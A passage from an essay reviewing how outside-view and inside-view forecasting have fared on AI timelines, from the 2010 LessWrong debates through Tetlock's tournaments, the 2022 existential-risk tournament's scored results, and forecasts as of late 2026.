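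Yudkowsky had no such data. In 2008 he wondered how often causal reasoning had beaten an extrapolated trend when the two conflicted, and couldn't think of a historical case. A commenter on his companion post *surface analogies and deep causes* pointed out that a critic can always call an outside view superficial, but most inside-view analyses turn out no better.

CronoDAS argued that a bright sixteen-year-old in a classroom can't count the protons in a gold atom. If well-funded cranks disputed the number, the student could only judge which side was more credible. Yudkowsky suggested working out whom to trust about the experimental results and reasoning from there. That helps with gold, but in 2009 nobody had experimental results on superhuman AI.

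Other readers complained about the missing dates. One wrote that a prediction that people will upload their minds into computers, with no date given, wouldn't be proved wrong even if nobody had done it by 2060. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't make up numbers he didn't have. That was honest, but it leaves his critics little to check. The Moore's law prediction, for example, can be proved wrong only after superhuman engineers exist. Another reader added that someone who expects self-improving AI next year should behave very differently from someone who expects it in 2100. Yudkowsky was already urging people to prepare for the danger, so he needed at least a rough idea of the date, and the weak inside view couldn't give him one.

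### What Tetlock's tournaments tested

The psychologist Philip Tetlock produced the best-known evidence on how forecasters should work, which Kokotajlo (2019) reviewed for the research group AI Impacts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its Brier score, which measures error as the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, was 60 percent better than the control group's in the first year and 78 percent better in the second.

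The project also gave a random selection of its volunteers about an hour of training, and they forecast more accurately than the others in all four years. Trained forecasters labeled their explanations with the principles they had used. Only one principle, the use of comparison classes, had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. This supports using base rates, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence for the training as a whole, because the course taught many things at once and the forecasters chose when to use each one.

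It also provides little evidence about the singularity. Most of the questions concerned geopolitical events between a month and a year away, and the organizers picked ones that could reasonably be given a probability between 10 and 90 percent. taw gave odds close to zero for events that might be decades off. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the results don't directly show whether reference classes help with long-range questions about AI. Tetlock advises forecasters to start with the outside view and then adjust it with the inside view, which allows the arguments that taw set aside.

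Even so, Kokotajlo concluded in 2019 that forecasters should use the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined". Two years later, he quoted that advice and retracted it.

### The dispute over the term

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo complained that people now used "outside view" to mean trend extrapolation, expert surveys, averages of several methods, corrections for bias, gut feelings about probability, and the sense that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. One model for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of things they call inside views. Someone had told him that since nobody has seen an AGI takeoff, people must use outside-view considerations to understand it. He thought this was backwards, because the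 outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to study.

Kokotajlo's main worry was that the good reputation of reference class forecasting was being "illicitly transferred" to everything else on the list. For example, a person who suspects a bias toward early dates might push a forecast later and credit the outside view, even though they chose the size of the correction by intuition and didn't check for biases in the other direction. His own 2019 review is a good example of the problem. In it, he treated "outside view" as another name for reference class forecasting, then counted the success of simple trend extrapolations in an earlier Tetlock tournament as strong evidence for reference class forecasting. In 2021 he listed trend extrapolation as a separate method.

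Kokotajlo wanted to keep all the methods and drop the two labels. After a comment from Yudkowsky, he added that a comparison with few cases or weak similarities should be called an analogy. Most of the reference classes in the comments on taw's essay, including taw's own, would count as analogies.

A critical review posted under *Taboo "Outside View"* defends the broader term. The reviewer had often reached better answers by remembering to take the outside view, and thought it covered more than reference classes. The reviewer argued that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", but nobody proposes giving those words up. On LessWrong, to taboo a word had meant setting it aside temporarily to recall what it stood for, and a permanent ban defeats that purpose. The reviewer would instead ask people which method they meant. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his stronger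 version. Another reader kept both terms, using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning about mechanisms, without implying that science had endorsed either.

The defenders have the better case for keeping the terms, since people plainly find the distinction useful. But Kokotajlo is right that calling a hunch an outside view doesn't give it the track record of a forecast based on counting past cases.

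People also stretch the opposite argument, that old statistics no longer apply. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, applies it to careers. Past success rates for founders and researchers come from people who worked without AI, so the post advises readers to be much more ambitious, and to hurry before AI no longer needs them. This is the Moore's law argument on a smaller scale, and it is reasonable as a claim about direction. But the post also estimates the size of the change, suggesting that an achievement that would have taken a lifetime in 2015 might now take months.

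A mathematics researcher replied that AI tools sped up their own output by 1.25 times at best, and asked who was getting the fivefold or greater gain that the post seemed to promise. One person's estimate from August 2025 is weak evidence about later tools. Still, a change in causes is only a reason to doubt the old rate, and someone has to measure the new one. The post also still relies partly on past cases. It assumes that projects will fail in the familiar ways, and it points readers to the people who lived through the arrival of writing, industry and computers for guidance.

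## How have the two styles of forecasting fared on AI since 2010?

### Grading old predictions

In the November 2009 thread under *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, Hanson proposed settling the argument with a list of past topics, giving the date of each, the answer each style of analysis suggested at the time, and the side that now looks right. He noted that this would mean taking an outside view of which view works better. After taw's January essay, another reader asked for a similar list of long-term forecasts about science and technology, arguing that a 5 percent chance for cryonics conflicts with the outside view only if well under 5 percent of similar forecasts came true.

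Nobody seems to have built Hanson's list. For *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for the nearest thing, systematic studies of past long-range forecasts, on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that makes such forecasts about its own work. He found only a few and could learn little from them. Most old forecasts came without probabilities, and many were too vague to grade. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that only played chess well would count. He also wanted to compare forecasts with a baseline, such as the continuation of the existing trend, because anyone can score well by making easy predictions.

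Of these studies, Albright (2002) has the clearest sample and scoring. Eight reviewers judged 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right. Albright argues that forecasters did better there because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, a trend they could extend.

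Other researchers found the same advantage for computing. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* gives forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 an average accuracy of 0.76, and those about information technologies were much more accurate than those about physical ones. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but they couldn't explain why from their data.

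These success rates are far above taw's "ridiculously tiny", but they don't refute that claim. Kahn and Wiener picked innovations they considered very likely, many of which extended existing technology, whereas taw was writing about technology that wasn't "even remotely here".

Fye and colleagues also found that experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods did best at predicting when. This slightly resembles Yudkowsky's claim that causal reasoning can predict the direction of change without predicting its timing. But experts can use base rates too, and extending a trend line is different from counting the outcomes of similar cases.

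The engineer and blogger Dan Luu came closest to Hanson's idea of sorting forecasts by style. He graded the predictions of futurists from a Wikipedia list and noted what each relied on. All of them did badly. Ray Kurzweil, who had claimed 86 percent accuracy, got 7 percent, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent. For contrast, Luu also graded people he remembered as good predictors. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 percent by drawing on deep knowledge of his field, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims.

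Luu admits that choosing the good predictors from memory could bias the comparison, so the percentages are weak evidence about which style is better in general. The reasons for the failures are more useful. Kurzweil extended curves of computer performance, while semiconductor engineers, who knew what drove those curves, expected the gains to slow. That example supports Yudkowsky, who had criticized Kurzweil for the same habit, though Caplan's perfect score supports taw.

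### The 2022 tournament

A better test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in Tetlock's earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The tournament ended on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

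The institute set two long-range questions about the arrival of powerful AI. For one, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would have to affirm that AGI existed. For the other, a single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives these medians:

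| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Date of the four-skill system | 2060 | 2046 |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and nine answered the other, so their medians are fragile. The superforecasters' estimates weren't very stable either. In a survey afterward, they gave a 3.8 percent chance that world output would grow more than 15 percent in some year by 2070, but a 3 percent chance that this would happen by 2100. The second number should be at least as high as the first, because any such year before 2070 is also before 2100.

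Even so, these superforecasters did not dismiss AI as taw had, since they gave it a three-quarters chance of coming by 2100. They disagreed with the experts mainly about how soon it would come and how much harm it would do. They put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the AI experts put it at 3 percent. Months of discussion didn't move either side much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

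By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The 38 questions included four AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (understanding long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-level performance in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

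| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Language models improved faster than people expected, and this affected all four results, so they are not four independent mistakes.

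A similar gap had appeared in a forecasting experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margins. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

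Across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated the progress of green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The superforecasters were more cautious than the experts, which made them more accurate on these questions but less accurate on AI.

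Individual forecasters from either group failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Pooling the forecasts helped a lot. The combined median may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This fits Albright's finding about computers, and it counts against the view that reference classes and reasoning about causes are the only options.

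The short-term scores are also weak evidence of who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

### How the forecasters reasoned

In the team summaries that Hadshar quotes, both sides used both inside-view and outside-view reasoning. The superforecasters' mistake about AI is therefore not clearly a failure of the outside view, even though Tetlock teaches forecasters to start from base rates.

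Those expecting slow progress argued from the outside view, pointing to about 75 years of overoptimistic predictions about AI, including Kurzweil's. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many others suspected the recent advances were more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. But the same side also made causal arguments for slow progress. They argued that larger models would need new breakthroughs, that most human behavior isn't recorded as training data, and that companies couldn't keep increasing their spending on computing at the same rate.

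Those expecting fast progress could point to recent AI milestones, which researchers had been reaching sooner than predicted. They also had a causal argument, the scaling hypothesis, which holds that bigger models trained with more computing power can reach AGI without another theoretical breakthrough. One team wrote that its members differed mainly in whether they projected from very recent trends or took "the long view". So even forecasters trained in base rates played reference class tennis, disagreeing over whether to count the last few years of AI predictions or the last 75.

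One team's notes contain a cleaner comparison, using figures that the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky had collected from several methods. Semi-informative priors, the adaptation of Laplace's rule that treats past years of research as failed attempts, gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 13 percent by 2060. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model gave more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2055. Cotra used the brain as a guide to estimate how much computing power such an AI would need, then estimated when someone could afford it.

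These two methods disagree sharply about the middle of the century but hardly at all about 2036, so an arrival in the next few years would be surprising under either. A causal model's accuracy also depends on the numbers people put into it. Cotra's own inputs gave a 46 percent chance that the necessary computing power would be affordable by 2050. Substituting some of the superforecasters' estimates lowered this to about 20 percent.

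The tournament therefore supports a narrower criticism, that the long record of disappointment made some forecasters slow to accept that AI research had changed, and that several of their causal arguments for delay also failed. Nobody ran a version comparing a group that used only reference classes with one that used only causal arguments, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

### Normal technology or a sharp break

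One of the tournament teams cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had been arguing that expectations for AI were too aggressive. In 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known current case for treating AI like earlier inventions. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the Internet, which took decades to change the world. New methods have to become useful products, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them.

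Narayanan and Kapoor use past cases better than taw does, because they compare AI with inventions that succeeded and explain why the lag in those cases should happen again. Their explanation also gives critics a specific claim to dispute. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputed it in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing that professionals were already taking up AI quickly, often without waiting for their employers to reorganize. More importantly, an AI company can use its own systems for research straight away. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance rapidly while hospitals and factories are still adapting.

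That reply is consistent with the history of electricity, because the cause it proposes was missing there. Electric motors didn't design better electric motors. Judging whether this cause is strong enough to matter requires evidence about AI research, which a list of earlier technologies can't provide.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming this happens this century.

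In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expected AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

A system good enough to replace AI researchers might still be a poor lawyer, so the 2027 date and the institute's dates could both be right. The second AI Futures forecast is harder to reconcile with the panel's medians. Two decades before those medians, the group gives around even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything, which is at least roughly as hard as beating 90th-percentile professionals in every office job. Part of the gap may come from timing, because the panel answered before the advances of the second half of 2026. The rest is disagreement about how quickly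 AI can improve itself. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one lab.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast, found that every group had moved its predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years and that none was especially reliable. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the forecasters were adjusting too slowly, but they don't show how much further the forecasts should move.

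### taw's claims in late 2026

taw's clearest mistake was giving very low odds to superhuman AI. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. That is superhuman performance in at least one demanding field. AI also does a growing share of the work of building new AI.

For AI, taw seems to have had in mind the class of beliefs in almost omnipotent beings, which still has no successes. This turned out to be the wrong comparison, because AI could surpass the best mathematicians without coming anywhere near omnipotence. The failure of every prophecy about gods therefore did not help predict this.

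taw had applied the phrase "technology which isn't even remotely here" to cryonics, but in 2010 it would have fitted an AI that does research mathematics just as well. The class now has a spectacular success. taw had allowed for a success rate above zero, though, and one success doesn't supply a rate. Anyone who picks AI from the class because it worked is doing what cousin_it complained about when people cited penicillin. A fair count would also have to include the technologies that people were predicting in 2010 and still don't have.

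The claim about a "new world" has held up better so far, at least by economic measures. Recent US figures for growth and productivity are ordinary for a growing economy. Axios reported in November that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a pace at which it would double in about 16 years. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

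In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson used his theory of growth modes to predict that within a century or so the economy would shift, over five years, to doubling every month or faster. If output doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Nothing like that has begun. But if the shift were equally likely to come in any year of a century, the chance of seeing nothing in the first 16 years would be 84 percent, so its absence so far is only weak evidence against him. One of his readers complained that if growth took off in 2130, most of them would not live to see him proved right.

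Whether there will be an intelligence explosion is also undecided, and reports from inside the industry conflict. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In an interview published the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Even if he is right, a faster schedule of new models falls far short of a drastic break in history.

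Nobody has revived a cryonics patient. This is weak evidence about the eventual odds, because supporters were counting on much more advanced medicine, perhaps many decades away. Dated predictions of very long life have done badly. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu points out that Kurzweil assumed life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually, when the actual US figure was about 0.2 years, and that he later kept postponing the date.

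Yudkowsky can fairly claim that taw was wrong to treat AI as a remote possibility, and that arguments about how minds work deserved consideration in 2010. He had declined to give dates, so he can't claim to have predicted the timing. Hanson, who relied on growth statistics, also had a better estimate than taw's, since he considered machines that replace human labor a serious prospect within a century.

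People who think about future technology may often be right about what is possible without knowing when it will happen. *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression, based on reading many old predictions rather than on a formal survey, that futurists judge feasibility much better than respectable opinion does but are often too optimistic about timing. An undated prediction can't be wrong about timing, but it also can never be proved wrong. taw's very low odds, which also had no date, had the opposite problem, because a single success could discredit them and no number of years without one could confirm them.

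Yudkowsky's more distinctive predictions remain untested. In late 2026, several companies have models of similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to a takeover by a single AI. But Yudkowsky was describing what would happen after AI took over its own improvement, and people still steer much of the work at the leading labs. The Moore's law argument can't be tested yet for the same reason.
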